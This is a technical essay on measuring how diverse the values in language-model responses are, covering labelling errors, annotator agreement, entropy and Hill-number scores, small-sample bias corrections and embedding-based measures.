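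Accuracy also varies greatly between values. F1 was 0.578 for protecting nature and 0.466 for tradition, which both have a distinctive vocabulary. It was only 0.021 for humility, so if a model often expressed humility, the labels would record little of it.

The number of values a prompted classifier assigns depends on its prompt. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, human annotators assigned about 0.6 values per sentence. Qwen2.5-72B assigned 1.07 when its prompt defined the 19 values and 1.50 when the prompt also described the circle, though F1 hardly changed. Adding that description would have increased the measured within-response range by 40%.

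### Which values get confused

Two classifiers with the same accuracy can distort a score differently, depending on which values they confuse. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten original Schwartz values. Twenty language models picked the main value in each text. They matched the reference label 68.3% of the time, and the best model, Gemma-4-26B, matched it 85.9% of the time. The reference label was among the models' top three choices 89.2% of the time.

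In about half of the errors, the models chose a value next to the correct one in the circle, twice as many as their general label preferences would predict. For several pairs of values, most of the confusions were in the same direction.

| True value | Mistaken for | How often | Reverse error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
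| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

When a model labels a universalism text as benevolence, it treats a demand for equal treatment of everyone as kindness to someone nearby. Universalism made up 10% of the texts but only 5.8% of the models' labels. Individual models had much larger biases. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation, and Granite-3.3-8B labelled 66% of the stimulation texts as hedonism.

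Real responses are probably harder to label than these texts, because Chetvergov and colleagues kept only texts on which two models had agreed and then chose the highest-scoring ones for each value.

### How far people agree

All of these scores treat human labels as correct, but people often disagree about which label to choose. In the Russian study, two annotators independently chose the same main value for 62.4% of the texts. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.58.

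Other studies report better agreement. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, two people agreed on whether a value was present with a kappa of 0.75, and the automated judge reached about 0.62 against human annotators on 240 examples. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared the scores that two language models and three data science students gave to chatbot responses. Every pairwise correlation was between 0.735 and 0.804, so the models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another.

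Epstein and colleagues found far less agreement in a much larger group. After training and a short test, 1,079 Americans rated posts from X (formerly Twitter) from 0 to 6 for each of the 19 values. The average rank correlation was 0.201 between two people rating the same post and 0.165 between a person and GPT-4o. Everyone who rated a post reading "Not all disabilities are visible!" saw concern for others in it, but they disagreed widely about whether it expressed humility.

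The measure can understate agreement, as Epstein and colleagues point out. Most ratings are zero, so a small difference on one value can reorder the whole list, and the calculation leaves out pairs of raters who both found no values. Still, some of the disagreement is systematic. For 8 of the 19 values, how strongly people held a value predicted how readily they saw it in a post. A panel of ambitious annotators might therefore rate a chatbot's career advice higher on achievement than another panel would.

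One approach is to label by consensus. After fine-tuning on the posts that people agreed about most, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with those of individual raters at 0.294, about as well as the average rating of eight or more other people did. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) justifies its automated labels similarly, citing earlier work in which language models matched the human consensus more often than individual annotators did. These results make a language model a reasonable stand-in for the average reader. But a consensus label hides any disagreement among readers about which values a piece of advice expresses.

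### The story morals that had no values

*Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) contains a result that depends on the annotator. Wu and Piper took plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country and language, and translated every summary into all 14 languages, which gave 196 passages. For each passage, three people each wrote the moral of the story, for a total of 588 human morals. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also each wrote one moral per passage, for another 392.

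A language model then labelled each moral for whether it expressed each of the ten Schwartz values. Wu and Piper ran this step twice, once with GPT-4o as the annotator (an appendix names o4-mini instead) and once with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first annotator labelled 35.9% of the human morals as expressing none of the ten values, compared with 4.8% for Gemini. For the morals written by models, the figures were 2.6% and 0.1%.

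The two annotators agreed on 85.3% of the individual yes-or-no labels and ranked the values in nearly the same order, so the method looks reliable by the usual standards. Gemini gave more yes labels, marking security as present in 65.1% of the human morals, compared with 17.3% for the other annotator.

The published percentages are enough to calculate two diversity measures: the average number of values per moral (the within-response range) and the effective number across all the labels in a group.

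| Measure | Annotator | Human morals | GPT-4o morals | Gemini morals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values per moral | GPT-4o | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Values per moral | Gemini | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Effective number | GPT-4o | 7.7 | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Effective number | Gemini | 8.0 | 7.0 | 7.3 |

Both annotators found that human morals each express fewer recognisable values than the models' morals do, but that the human morals as a group cover the ten values more evenly. They disagreed about the sizes of these differences. GPT-4o's morals contain about twice as many values as the human ones according to one annotator and about a fifth more according to the other. The human lead over GPT-4o in effective number shrinks from 1.9 to 1.0 when the annotator changes. The choice of annotator also affects comparisons between models. The first annotator found security in 44.9% of GPT-4o's morals and 24.0% of Gemini's,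 while Gemini, as the second annotator, found it in 73.0% and 70.4%.

The unlabelled morals are a particular problem when comparing models with people. Entropy over value labels ignores texts that have none, so with the first annotator's labels it leaves out more than a third of the human morals and almost none of the models'. The omitted texts are unlikely to be a random sample. People wrote morals such as "Fate always finds you", which fits no Schwartz value well, while GPT-4o wrote about selfless love and sacrifice. If people differ from models mainly by expressing things that aren't on Schwartz's list, a measure based on that list will miss much of the difference.

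When cleaning their data, Wu and Piper replaced about 12% of the human morals because these morals looked too much like a language model's work. This may have removed some genuine human morals that resembled the models'. They treat the value labels as a way to compare groups, not as ground truth. Even comparing groups requires the annotator to make the same kinds of error on human and model text, and the share of unlabelled morals suggests that the annotator may not.

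### How labelling errors change the score

The effect of errors on a diversity score can be calculated if each response has one true value and gets one label. Let p_i be the true share of responses with value i, and let C_ij be the probability that the classifier gives label j to a response whose true value is i. The table of these probabilities, C, is the confusion matrix. Each of its rows sums to 1, because every response gets some label. The share of responses that end up with label j is then

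q_j = Σ p_i C_ij

where the sum runs over all the true values i. The researcher wants the entropy of p but can only calculate the entropy of q.

Suppose a model rests every answer on honesty, so its true entropy is zero. A classifier with 90% accuracy reads the answers, and its errors spread evenly over four other labels. The observed shares are 0.9 for honesty and 0.025 for each of the others, which gives

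H = −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 4 × 0.025 ln 0.025) = 0.46 nats

The effective number is 1.59 when it should be 1. Longer lists increase this error because the mislabelled responses can be spread over more labels. With 18 other labels, as on the refined Schwartz list, the same 90% accuracy gives 0.61 nats and an effective number of 1.85.

Actual classifiers can do much worse than this. On average, the models that Chetvergov and colleagues tested labelled 47.5% of universalism texts correctly and 29.5% as "benevolence". If a chatbot expressed only universalism, these error rates would give an effective number between about 3 and 5, depending on how the remaining 23% of labels were distributed.

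Errors can also hide diversity. If a chatbot's answers split evenly between universalism and benevolence, the true effective number is 2. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mislabelled 80% of universalism as benevolence. A classifier that did the same and made no other errors would report 10% universalism and 90% benevolence for this chatbot, lowering the effective number to 1.38. If it mislabelled all universalism as benevolence, the effective number would be 1, as if every answer expressed the same value.

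If labelling errors that confuse two categories are as common in one direction as in the other, the measured entropy can't be lower than the true entropy. Errors that run mostly one way can raise or lower it. Several of the confusions in the Russian study ran mostly one way, so it isn't safe to treat measured entropy as an upper limit on the true entropy.

### Correcting for the errors

If C is known, the equation can be run backwards. In matrix form the observed shares are q = Cᵀp, where Cᵀ is C with its rows and columns swapped, so the estimate of the true shares is

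p = (Cᵀ)⁻¹q

Suppose all five labels in the honesty example have the same 90% accuracy and the same even spread of errors. The correction then simplifies to p_i = (q_i − 0.025)/0.875. Honesty's observed share of 0.9 becomes 1, the other four become 0, and the entropy returns to zero.

In real samples, noise can make the formula produce impossible shares. If 93 of 100 responses get the label "honesty", the same formula estimates honesty's true share at 103% and makes at least one other share negative. Researchers can restrict the estimate to possible shares, but some of the noise will still affect the entropy.

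The correction amplifies sampling error more as the classifier gets worse. With two values and 90% accuracy on each, it divides by 0.8, which increases the sampling error in q by a quarter. At 60% accuracy it divides by 0.2, and the error grows fivefold. With 100 responses split evenly, the standard error of a share would then be about 25 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. At 50% the labels carry no information and C has no inverse. C also has no inverse when the classifier treats two values identically, because two rows of C are then equal, and no calculation can separate those values. The remedy is to use a better classifier or merge the two labels.

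Estimating C also takes a lot of labelling. With 50 responses trusted to contain a value, an estimated accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If the value appears in 5% of responses, someone would have to read about 1,000 to find those 50. When two careful readers agree only 62% of the time, it's also unclear whose labels to trust. One option is to calculate C separately for each reader and report the range of corrected scores.

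A classifier tends to make the same errors on similar responses, but the matrix C gives only average error rates over many different texts. If a chatbot writes nearly the same answer 100 times, the classifier may give all of them the same wrong label. The observed entropy is then zero, which is correct, and applying the average correction would distort it. Responses to a single prompt are often this similar, so the hand-labelled sample should come from the same prompts as the main data.

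When a response can have several labels, each value needs its own correction. Say the classifier detects a value in a fraction a of the responses that express it, and wrongly reports it in a fraction b of those that don't. If it reports the value in a fraction r of all responses, the true fraction is

t = (r − b)/(a − b)

Even a small b matters when the list of values is long. If b is 2% for each of 19 values, a response that expresses none of them still gets 0.38 labels on average, and a hundred such responses together would probably appear to express most of the values.

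Comparing models with people requires estimating a and b separately for each group. In the story-moral data, switching from the first annotator to Gemini roughly tripled the number of values labelled per human moral but raised the number per GPT-4o moral by only two thirds, so a correction estimated from the models' text could be wrong for the human text.

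## Turning labels into a diversity score

Once every response has a label, computing a diversity score takes a line or two of arithmetic. Several formulas are in common use, and the choice of formula can change which of two models scores as more diverse. A score from a few dozen responses can also be badly wrong even when every label is right.

### One data set, six scores

Suppose that a model answers the coffee-fund prompt 100 times. The classifier labels 70 responses as honesty, 15 as compassion, 10 as autonomy and 5 as self-protection. The list also includes loyalty, which no response expresses and which therefore adds nothing to the entropy:

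H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.15 ln 0.15 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.05 ln 0.05) = 0.91 nats

| Score | Formula | Result | What raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richness | number of labels that appear | 4 | any new label, however rare |
| Shannon entropy | −Σ p ln p | 0.91 nats | new labels and a more even spread |
| Effective number | exp(H) | 2.5 | the same, on a scale of equally common values |
| Normalized entropy | H / ln 5 | 0.57 | the same, as a share of the maximum for this list |
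| Inverse Simpson index | 1 / Σ p² | 1.9 | a more even spread, mainly among the common labels |
| Berger-Parker index | 1 / largest p | 1.4 | a smaller share for the most common label |

The inverse Simpson index is the average number of random pairs of responses someone would need to draw to find a pair with the same label. For these responses, the chance that two drawn with replacement have the same label is Σ p² = 0.525, so the index is 1/0.525 ≈ 1.9.

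*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) uses an older division of diversity into variety (how many categories appear), balance (how evenly the items spread over them) and disparity (how different the categories are). Richness depends only on variety. The other scores in the table combine variety and balance in different proportions, and none of them accounts for disparity.

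### Hill numbers

Four of the six scores belong to one family, the Hill numbers, which the ecologist Mark Hill introduced in 1973:

D_q = (Σ p^q)^(1/(1−q))

The sum covers only the labels that appear. The order q sets how much rare labels matter. At q = 0, each label adds 1 to the sum, which gives richness. At q = 2, the formula becomes the inverse Simpson index. The exponent is undefined at q = 1, but as q approaches 1 the result approaches exp(H), the effective number. As q grows without limit, the result approaches the Berger-Parker index. Every Hill number equals n when n labels are equally common, so they all share the same units.

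For a given data set, D_q falls as q rises, unless the labels that appear are equally common. The drop can be steep. *Entropy and Diversity* gives the example of great apes, which comprise eight species, though 99.99% of individuals are human. Richness is therefore 8, but nearly every other Hill number is almost exactly 1.

The choice of q can reverse a comparison. If a second model splits its responses evenly between honesty and compassion, all its Hill numbers are 2. The first model scores 4, 2.5, 1.9 and 1.4 at orders 0, 1, 2 and infinity, so it is more diverse than the second at orders 0 and 1 but less diverse at orders 2 and infinity. Such reversals are common in real data. Leinster cites counts of marine organisms at 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf, where the ranking depended on q for at least 53 of the 120 pairs of sites. He suggests plotting D_q for all values of q, which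 makes it harder to pick an order that favors a particular conclusion.

For machine-labelled values, q = 0 is a poor choice because a single mislabelled response can add a whole value to the count. A reasonable default is q = 1, and reporting q = 2 beside it shows how much the score depends on rare labels.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) points out that Hill numbers also require the true shares to be known. 100 labelled responses give only estimates of those shares.

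### The list of values changes the score

Dividing entropy by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of values on the list, gives a score between 0 and 1. This score depends partly on how many values the list includes that no response expressed, which makes it hard to compare studies that use different lists. If the same 100 responses received the same four labels from a list of 19 values, the normalized entropy would be 0.31 instead of 0.57. With a list of 60, it would be 0.22, while the Hill numbers would be the same for all three lists.

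Dividing by the logarithm of the number of labels that actually appear avoids this problem, but the score can then fall when the model expresses an additional value. The example scores 0.91/ln 4 = 0.66. If one of the honesty responses expressed loyalty instead, the entropy would rise from 0.91 to 0.97 nats, but the normalized score would fall to 0.60 because the divisor would grow to ln 5.

Raw entropy isn't comparable across label lists of different lengths either, since a longer list allows a higher score. *Improving Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models with Possibility Exploration Fine-Tuning* (Mai and Carson-Berndsen, 2024) had chatbots play a random person in 300 conversations, then computed the entropy of the characters' gender, age group, occupation and other attributes. There are more occupations than genders, so occupation can score higher even if the characters are spread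 less evenly across it. Two chatbots can be compared on occupation, but one chatbot's occupation score can't be compared with its gender score.

Splitting a label with share p into new labels that have entropy h among themselves raises the total entropy by p × h. If a more detailed list divides the 70 honesty responses evenly between honesty and candour, the entropy rises by 0.7 × 0.69 = 0.49 nats, and the effective number goes from 2.5 to 4.1. Splitting the 10 autonomy responses evenly would only raise the effective number to 2.7. Merging has the opposite effect, so using a single label for compassion and autonomy would lower the effective number from 2.5 to 2.1.

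For a long list, a simpler summary is the share of labels that go to the ten most common values. This is easy to explain, but it ignores how the labels are divided among those ten. Suppose the top ten of 60 values take 80% of the labels, and the other 50 split the rest equally. The effective number is 5.8 if one value has 71% and the next nine have 1% each, but 23 if all ten have 8%.

The top-ten share is also too high in small samples, because values rank in the top ten partly by luck. If 60 values are equally common, the true share is 17%, but in a sample of 50 responses the top ten would typically have nearly half of the labels.

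### Responses that express several values

The formulas assume that each response has one label. When responses express several values, the researcher has to decide what to count. For example, in a set of 100 responses, 50 might mention only honesty, while the other 50 mention honesty first, then compassion, autonomy and self-protection.

| What counts as one item | Resulting shares | Effective number |
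|---|---|---|
| Each mention of a value | honesty 40%, the others 20% each | 3.8 |
| Each response, divided equally among its values | honesty 62.5%, the others 12.5% each | 2.9 |
| Each response, labelled with its whole set of values | two sets, 50% each | 2 |
| Each response, labelled with its first value | honesty 100% | 1 |

Counting every mention of a value gives the longer responses four times the weight of the short ones, so the score mixes the range of values within each response with the variation between responses. Treating each response's full set of values as a single label separates the two, but 19 values can form more than 500,000 different sets, and nearly every response might end up with its own label. Dividing each response's weight equally among its values is a workable compromise if the average number of values per response (2.5 here) is reported next to the score.

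### Variation within prompts and between them

Pooling the labels from several prompts mixes two kinds of variation, and a short derivation separates them. Let w_x be the share of responses that come from prompt x, and let p(v|x) be the share of those responses that express value v. The pooled share of v is then p(v) = Σ w_x p(v|x), and the pooled entropy is

H = −Σ_x w_x Σ_v p(v|x) ln p(v)

Now replace ln p(v) with ln p(v|x) − ln[p(v|x)/p(v)], which is the same quantity. The entropy splits into two sums:

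H = Σ_x w_x H_x + Σ_x w_x Σ_v p(v|x) ln[p(v|x)/p(v)]

In the first sum, H_x is the entropy of the responses to prompt x alone, so this part is the average within-prompt entropy. The second part is the mutual information between value and prompt. It measures how much knowing the prompt helps someone predict the value, and it is zero when every prompt produces the same mixture of values. (It is also the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the prompts' distributions.)

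Three imaginary models, each answering two prompts equally often, have the same pooled entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

| Responses to prompt 1 | Responses to prompt 2 | Average within-prompt entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| always value A | always value B | 0 | 0.69 |
| half A, half B | half A, half B | 0.69 | 0 |
| 90% A, 10% B | 10% A, 90% B | 0.33 | 0.37 |

When a user repeats a question, the first model always expresses the same value, while the second is equally likely to express either of two values. Taking exponentials turns the sum of within-prompt and between-prompt entropy into the product that Jost uses for ecological communities. For the third model, a diversity of 1.38 within prompts times 1.44 between them gives a total of 2.

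The interpretation of the mutual information depends on the prompts. Some mutual information is expected when the prompts are unrelated questions, since advice about theft and advice about grief should rest on different values. If the prompts are two wordings of the same question, it shows that the phrasing affects the advice. A sample with several wordings per question needs three terms: the average entropy within a wording, the mutual information between value and wording within each question, and the mutual information between value and question. The last term also depends on the choice of questions, so adding one about a new subject can raise it without any change in the model.

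With only one response per prompt, the within-prompt entropy is always zero, and the formula attributes all the variety to the prompts.

### Why small samples score too low

Putting the observed shares into the entropy formula gives the plug-in estimate. This estimate is too low on average because a small sample misses rare values and chance makes equally common values look unequal.

The size of the error follows from the curvature of the function −p ln p. To a first approximation, random error in an observed share lowers that label's contribution by the variance of the share divided by 2p. The variance is p(1 − p)/n for n responses, so the contribution falls by (1 − p)/2n. Over K labels, the total shortfall is (K − 1)/2n. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (Arora, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) gives the full proof.

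For the 100 responses with four labels, the shortfall is 0.015 nats, which hardly matters. For 60 values and 50 responses, it is 59/100 = 0.59 nats, which makes the effective number too low by a factor of 1.8. About 590 responses would reduce the shortfall to 0.05 nats.

The approximation becomes inaccurate when the sample is small. *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) shows that the plug-in estimate is reliable only when the sample is much larger than the number of categories. If 60 values are equally common, the true entropy is 4.09 nats, but the plug-in estimate from 50 responses averages about 3.43. This shortfall of 0.67 nats reduces the effective number of values from 60 to about 31.

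### Corrections

The simplest correction, named after Miller and Madow, adds (K − 1)/2n to the plug-in estimate of entropy, where K is the number of possible values and n is the number of responses. However, K is hard to know. In the example with 60 equally common values, a typical sample of 50 responses would contain about 34. Setting K to 34 raises the effective number from 31 to about 43, and setting it to 60 raises it to about 56. But if a model expressed honesty in all 50 responses, setting K to 60 would give an effective number of 1.8 instead of 1.

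Other corrections estimate how much the sample has missed. The Chao-Shen method starts from coverage, the combined true share of all the values that have appeared so far. If f₁ is the number of values that appear exactly once, the estimated coverage is C = 1 − f₁/n. The reasoning is that a sample with many one-off values has probably missed many others. The method multiplies each observed share by C, then divides each label's contribution by the probability that the label would appear at all:

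H = −Σ C p ln(C p) / [1 − (1 − C p)^n]

In the main example, no value appears exactly once, so C is 1 and the entropy rises only slightly, from 0.914 to 0.915 nats. If every response had a different label, C would be 0 and the formula would be undefined.

*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) compared eight estimators on samples of ten items from 72 artificial distributions. When there were more labels than sampled items and the labels were equally common, the typical error was 1.39 nats for the plug-in estimate, 0.73 for Chao-Shen, and 0.49 for the paper's own method, which refines the estimate of the missing share. When there were no more labels than sampled items, the errors were much closer together, at 0.33, 0.26 and 0.25 nats respectively. No method removes the error in every case, and the estimates from the least biased methods tend to vary most from sample to sample.

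The same problem appears in real language-model output. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) grouped five models' answers to questions by meaning and compared entropy estimates from 10 answers with a reference value from 100. On biomedical questions, the plug-in estimate's mean squared error ranged from 1.64 to 2.04 across models, and Chao-Shen's ranged from 0.96 to 1.31. The reference value was itself an estimate, so these figures may differ from the errors relative to the true entropy.

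Sometimes it is enough to check that a correction would not change the conclusion. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) uses five samples per step to test whether a model's uncertainty falls steadily as it reasons. With so few samples, the Miller-Madow correction can be as large as 0.4 nats. But one extra distinct answer changes the correction by only 0.1 nats, which is less than the smallest rise in entropy that broke the pattern (0.12 nats). The results therefore hold as long as the number of distinct answers changes by no more than one between steps.

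### Mutual information errs in the other direction

Within-prompt entropy is estimated from fewer responses than pooled entropy, so the plug-in method underestimates it more. This makes the estimate of mutual information, which is pooled entropy minus within-prompt entropy, too high. With R prompts, N responses in total and K values in use, the excess is roughly (R − 1)(K − 1)/2N. For five wordings with 20 responses each, that is 0.08 nats if the model uses five values and 0.36 nats if it uses 19. With 19 values, the estimated diversity between wordings would be 1.4 even if the phrasing had no effect, when the correct figure would be 1.

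Errors of this kind have inflated published results. Arora and colleagues repeated a study of whether the grammatical gender of nouns for inanimate things is related to the adjectives people use with them. Replacing the plug-in estimate with a better one roughly halved the normalized mutual information, from 20% to 11% in Italian and from 20.5% to 10.5% in Spanish. The relationship remained statistically significant in five of the seven languages.

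Corrections can fail here too. In *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), a study of neural networks, the Miller-Madow correction produced mutual information estimates as low as −3.2 bits when the data were too sparse, although mutual information can't be negative. The coverage-based corrections barely changed the plug-in value, which is a more dangerous failure because the results look believable.

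A shuffle test is a good way to check whether the mutual information could be due to chance. The researcher randomly reassigns the value labels among the wordings, recomputes the mutual information and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the original figure is no higher than most of the shuffled ones, there is no good evidence that the wording matters.

### Intervals and fair comparisons

A bootstrap interval shows how much a score might change with a new sample. The researcher draws 100 responses at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recomputes the effective number. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For the main example, the interval runs from roughly 2 to 3, so a second model with an effective number of 2.8 would not be clearly more diverse than the first.

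A bootstrap should resample whole responses, because values from the same response are not independent evidence. To generalize to other questions, the researcher should resample whole questions. Bootstrapping does not remove the score's downward bias. Resamples cannot include values missing from the original sample, and they leave out some of its rare values, so their scores tend to be even lower.

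Comparing models with different numbers of responses calls for rarefaction, which means randomly discarding responses from the larger samples until they match the smallest. Matching the number of responses still favours the less diverse model, because fifty responses may include all of a repetitive model's labels but only some of a varied model's. Ecologists therefore often match samples by coverage, the estimated share of the whole population that belongs to species found in the sample.

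### Counting the claims in model outputs

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) applied most of these ideas to claims about the world. They tested 27 models on 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 prompt templates such as a request for an essay on the topic.

1. Generate. Each model answered from memory and again with extracts from web pages in its prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This gave 1.7 million responses.
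2. Decompose. Llama 3.1 70B broke the responses into 70 million separate claims, working through three sentences at a time.
3. Cluster. A smaller model compared each claim with the six most similar ones. Two claims could share a cluster if each implied the other.
4. Match coverage. The researchers cut every model's claims on a topic down to the lowest coverage that any model had reached.
5. Score. They computed exp(H) over the clusters and averaged it across topics, with bootstrap intervals.

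Wright and colleagues rejected richness because it ignores how common each claim is. They preferred exp(H) to raw entropy for the same reason Jost did.

The scores rose over time in every model family except Qwen. GPT-5, from August 2025, had an effective number of 2,621 claims per topic, more than five times GPT-4o's. The top web pages from a Google search scored 19% higher than GPT-5, at 3,110. This gap is probably an underestimate, because the search results had lower coverage than the models and the researchers could not extend them to match. Adding web extracts raised the average model's score from about 940 to about 1,600. Compared with medium-sized models, small models scored about 220 higher and large models about 190 lower.

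Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorize more and so repeat themselves. Another possibility is that small models make more mistakes, and the score counts a false claim as a new one. The score alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and Wright and colleagues say that diversity needs to be read alongside factual accuracy.

Clustering errors also affect the totals, because a claim wrongly left out of a cluster is counted as new. In an automated check, about 14% of the unclustered claims tested should have joined an existing cluster. These misses affect rankings less than absolute figures, provided they are about equally common for every model.

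The design also combines three kinds of variation in one score. The total of 1.7 million responses works out to one per template, topic and setting for each model. A model could reach the same score by making many claims in each essay, by answering the same request differently each time, or by responding strongly to the wording of the template. The combined score may be the right measure of what a whole population of users will read, but researchers studying the values in a model's advice need to separate the three.

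A high effective number also doesn't show whose knowledge the claims reflect. For topics specific to eight countries, Wright and colleagues counted only claims that matched Wikipedia. The models' claims reflected the English version significantly better than the local-language version for five of the countries, and the local-language version significantly better for none.

### Values that resemble one another

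All the scores so far treat honesty and integrity as being as different as honesty and power. In 2012 Leinster and Cobbold proposed a version of the Hill numbers that takes similarity into account, and *Entropy and Diversity* develops it. The researcher first gives every pair of values a similarity between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical). The ordinariness of value i is its average similarity to the value in a randomly chosen response:

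o_i = Σ_j Z_ij p_j

where Z_ij is the similarity between values i and j. A rare value can still be quite ordinary if a common value closely resembles it. At order 1, the effective number becomes

D = exp(−Σ p_i ln o_i)

If different values have zero similarity, o_i equals p_i and the formula gives the usual exp(H). For an even split between two values with similarity z, the result is 2/(1 + z) at every order. An even split between honesty and integrity scores 1.1 if their similarity is 0.8, while one between honesty and power scores 1.8 if their similarity is 0.1.

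Rao's quadratic entropy uses the same information more directly. It is the average dissimilarity between two randomly chosen responses:

Q = Σ_i Σ_j p_i p_j (1 − Z_ij)

Q is 0.10 for the mixture of honesty and integrity and 0.45 for the mixture of honesty and power. At order 2, the similarity-sensitive effective number is 1/(1 − Q), so it always ranks models in the same order as Q.

Allowing for similarity largely solves the problem of split categories. When the more detailed list divided honesty into honesty and candour, the effective number rose from 2.5 to 4.1. If those two labels have a similarity of 0.9 and the other pairs have none, it rises only to 2.6. Allowing for similarity also reduces the effect of some labelling errors. If every response is based on honesty but the classifier labels 10% of them as integrity, the ordinary effective number is 1.38, but it falls to 1.04 if the two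 values have a similarity of 0.8.

Similarity can also change which of two samples is more diverse. Leinster describes butterfly counts from a rainforest in Ecuador, where the canopy was at least as diverse as the understorey at every order when all species counted as completely different. Most of the canopy butterflies belonged to three species of one genus. When species in the same genus were given a similarity of 0.5, the understorey was more diverse at most orders. Similarly, a model that often invokes honesty, candour and integrity could score as more diverse than another model when these values count as completely different, but less diverse when they count as similar.

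The weak point is the choice of similarities between values. An even mixture of the two most distant Schwartz values has an effective number of 1.9 if similarity is set to 1 − d, where d is the distance between two values around the circle of 19. The effective number is 1.4 if similarity is set to exp(−d), another standard conversion. Neither conversion is obviously right. Text-similarity software isn't a safe alternative because it could rate a value and its opposite as nearly identical. Wright and colleagues found that it scored the similarity of two sentences at 0.94 when one said that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory and the other said that he is not.

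One way to set the similarity between two values is to ask people how many values an even mixture of them should count as. If they answer d, the similarity is 2/d − 1, so an answer of 1.2 gives 0.67. This takes effort for a long list, and people will disagree. But ignoring similarity treats all the values as completely different, which gives the highest score.

Researchers can also measure spread without assigning each response to a single value. *Do LLMs Have Values?* represents each model as a cloud of points in a space with one dimension for each of the ten basic Schwartz values, and measures the cloud's spread by adding the variances along the ten dimensions. Twice this sum is the average squared distance between two random points, which makes it a form of Rao's measure. Like any single figure for spread, it can be the same for a model that alternates between two opposite positions and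 one whose answers cover everything in between.

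## Measuring variety without a list of values

A score based on a list of values can only measure the values on that list, and the classifier that applies the list adds errors. Many studies instead compare the text of the responses directly. This is less work and can detect differences that nobody thought to list, but the score may reflect differences in wording or subject matter rather than values.

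### Two test cases

Here are two invented sets of replies to the coffee-fund question. Every reply in set A is based on honesty. The replies in set B are based on five values that favor different actions by the user.

| Set A | Set B |
|---|---|
| Tell your manager the whole truth. | What matters most here is honesty. |
| Keeping quiet would be a lie. | What matters most here is loyalty. |
| Don't cover up what she did. | What matters most here is compassion. |
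| Be open about everything you saw. | What matters most here is autonomy. |
| Honest people speak out about theft. | What matters most here is self-protection. |

A measure of the variety of values should rank B above A. The effective number does this when the labels are correct, because it is 1 for A and 5 for B.

### Repeated wording

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The distinct n-gram score divides the number of different n-grams by the total number. Set A has 28 different words out of 30, so it scores 0.93 for single words, and set B has 10 out of 30, so it scores 0.33. For pairs of words, the scores are 1 and 0.36. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, average the scores for runs of one, two and three words. They always sample 40,000 n-grams because longer texts repeat more words and would otherwise score lower.

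The compression ratio is the size of the combined responses divided by their size after a program such as gzip has compressed them. A high ratio means low diversity. In set B, the program can store "What matters most here is" once and refer back to it four times, while set A has little repeated text. Both measures therefore wrongly rank set A as more diverse than set B.

### Distances between embeddings

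An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings. It equals 1 when they point the same way. The distance between two responses is 1 minus their similarity, and the mean pairwise distance is the average over all pairs of responses. *Artificial Hivemind*, the study of repetition within and between models, used the same idea.

Embeddings are better than n-grams at recognising a paraphrase, but they respond strongly to topic and shared wording. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that a common scale for rating similarity is based mainly on topic and leaves out negation. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a sentence saying that funding "may be available" and one saying that it "may very well be available" had a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98.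 *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) reports that similarities between texts on one subject typically fall within a band only 0.05 to 0.10 wide, even when the sentiments are opposite. All replies to the coffee-fund question share a topic, so differences in their values may have little effect on their similarity scores.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) reports a nearly direct test of the two sets. It compared small edits that reversed a decision with texts that restated the decision in new words. On average, the reversals shared 72% of their vocabulary with the original, close to the 71% shared by any two sentences in set B, while the restatements shared 6%. In all 180 comparisons, the restatement moved the embedding farther than the reversal did, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. Set A would therefore almost certainly get the higher score.

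The embeddings still reflected the reversals. Once the comparison controlled for shared words, reversing the decision moved the embedding more than restating it in 29 of 36 cases. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) similarly found that about 20 directions within an ordinary embedding were enough to recover people's preferences. A researcher could train a model to find the directions that track values, but labelling the examples it needs would bring back much of the work that embeddings were supposed to save.

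### The Vendi score

The Vendi score, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, converts similarities into an effective number without any labels. It takes a table K of the similarities between n responses, with 1 for each response's similarity to itself, and divides every entry by n. The eigenvalues of the result, λ, measure the strength of the independent directions in which the responses vary. They sum to 1, so they can take the place of shares in the usual formula:

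VS = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

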